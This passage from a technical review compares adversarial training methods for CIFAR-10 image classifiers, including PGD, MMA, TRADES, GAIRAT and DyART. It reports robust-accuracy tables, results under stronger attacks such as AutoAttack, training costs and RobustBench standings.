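The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks. Ding and colleagues used 320 attacks on each image, combining PGD attacks on the network itself with attacks transferred from their other networks. The number after each method is its budget or cap in units of 1/255. TRADES is a variant of PGD training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against a separate robustness term.

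| Training | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% |
| PGD, 16 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% |
| PGD, 24 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| MMA, 12 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 11.5% |
| MMA, 20 | 86.6% | 66.9% | 46.9% | 16.6% |
| MMA, 32 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% |

MMA training was much less sensitive to its cap than PGD training was to its budget. Raising the cap from 12 to 32 lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 4 points, while raising PGD's budget from 8 to 16 lowered it by 16. But PGD training with a well-chosen budget did about as well as MMA training. In ℓ2, the Carlini–Wagner attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 1.03 for MMA training with a cap of 2 and 1.01 for PGD training with a budget of 1, and the two networks had almost the same accuracy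 on unaltered images.

Ding and colleagues also used DDN to track the ℓ2 distances of 500 CIFAR-10 training images from the decision boundary during training. At the end, 37.8% were within 0.05 of the boundary under PGD training at a budget of 2.5, compared with 20.4% under MMA training with a cap of 3. They concluded that PGD training stops making progress on hard images. Both shares are close to the networks' error rates on unaltered test images, about 35% and 18%, so many of these images may have been misclassified. A smaller PGD budget would also have been a fairer comparison, since a budget of 2.5 had already greatly reduced that network's accuracy.

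MMA's lead in ℓ∞ shrank as the attacks got stronger. The MMA network with a cap of 32 had 50.2% robust accuracy at 8/255 under PGD attacks on the network itself, compared with 46.5% for the PGD-trained network. Attacks transferred from other networks reduced MMA's score to 47.2% and left the PGD-trained network's unchanged. A second MMA network with the same settings and a different random seed scored 46.0%, below the PGD-trained one. Transferred attacks had a larger effect on the MMA network trained without the added ordinary loss, cutting its robust accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3%. Ding and colleagues did not think gradient masking was the cause, because a gradient-free attack on the first 100 test images found nothing that PGD had missed. Still, transferred attacks succeeded where direct attacks failed, so the direct attacks were missing some adversarial examples.

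Xu and colleagues later trained larger CIFAR-10 networks with several methods, including MMA and their own DyART, and tested the networks with AutoAttack. GAIRAT, short for geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, uses PGD with a fixed budget but gives more weight to images whose label changes after fewer PGD steps. MAIL, used here with TRADES, weights images by their margin instead.

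| Training | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.7% | 71.2% | 53.2% | 16.1% |
| TRADES | 82.9% | 70.7% | 54.3% | 21.6% |
| MMA | 83.2% | 64.4% | 44.0% | 13.8% |
| GAIRAT | 86.6% | 64.6% | 38.2% | 7.6% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 84.0% | 69.1% | 50.1% | 17.0% |
| DyART | 85.6% | 71.7% | 54.7% | 20.8% |

MMA training was now 9 points behind PGD training at 8/255. The networks and training recipes differ from those in the MMA paper, so the stronger attack may not explain the whole reversal.

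The GAIRAT paper had reported that the weights made adversarial training more robust, but under AutoAttack GAIRAT scored 15 points lower than plain PGD training. The number of PGD steps is only a rough measure of distance, and Xu and colleagues cite evidence that it often misidentifies which images are vulnerable. MAIL's weights have a similar weakness because they depend on the margin, and an image with a large margin can still be close to the boundary if the margin falls steeply. This was the case for the picture whose nearest rival class was "truck" even though the truck logit was low.

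### DyART follows the gradient of the distance

DyART (Dynamics-Aware Robust Training) uses the full formula, including the denominator. For an image at distance R, it adds a penalty of e^(−αR)/α to the ordinary loss only if R is below a threshold. The penalty falls more steeply at small distances, which is meant to focus training on the most vulnerable images.

FAB usually computes a gradient for every class. To avoid this, Xu and colleagues run it on a soft boundary like the one in MMA training. They multiply the logits by 5 inside the smooth substitute and divide the result by 5. With ten classes, this keeps the soft margin within 0.44 of the real one, whereas the difference can reach 2.2 in MMA training.

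The search is still rough. For about 85% of correctly classified images, FAB with 100 iterations found a point on the real boundary that met the conditions for a local ℓ∞ minimum. With the 20 iterations that DyART uses, hardly any points met all the conditions, so Xu and colleagues dropped the strictest one during training.

DyART reduced the movement in the wrong direction. On the ordinarily trained network, the boundary moved closer to 15.3% of the images within 4/255 of it, compared with 29.2% under PGD training. But the effect on robust accuracy was small. At 8/255, DyART led PGD training by 1.5 points and TRADES by 0.4, and at 16/255 TRADES was ahead. Xu and colleagues report twelve settings of DyART for this network, and at 8/255 six scored above TRADES and six below. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small ImageNet pictures, DyART led PGD training by 1.6 points and TRADES by 1.3 at 8/255,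 and it was more accurate than both on unaltered images.

Weighting vulnerable images more heavily seems to contribute little to these results. With α = 3, the weight e^(−αR) of an image at distance R falls only from 1 at the boundary to 0.91 at 8/255 and 0.83 at the threshold of 16/255. Setting α to zero, which weights all distances below the threshold equally, gave 54.8% at 8/255, compared with 54.7% for α = 3.

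### What it costs and who uses it

Xu and colleagues timed one training step on 128 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18. Ordinary training took 46 milliseconds, ten-step PGD training took 531, and TRADES took 573. DyART took 743 milliseconds with ten search iterations and 1,171 with its usual 20, which is more than twice as long as PGD training and 25 times as long as ordinary training. DDN training needs 100 gradients per image for the attack alone, ten times as many as ten-step PGD.

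Extra data has raised robustness far more than the choice between these methods has. Training with 10 million additional images from a generative model raised DyART's robust accuracy at 8/255 from 54.7% to 63.9%, and raised its accuracy on unaltered images to 93.7%. RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 model reaches 75.28% robust accuracy, with nearly the same accuracy on unaltered images. This gap doesn't show which method is better, because the models differ too much in size and training.

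The four models that lead RobustBench's categories all use MeanSparse, which modifies a network after fixed-budget adversarial training, so training on nearest adversarial examples does not explain their rankings. Newer models may be trained differently, but the leaderboard has no entries from 2025 or 2026.
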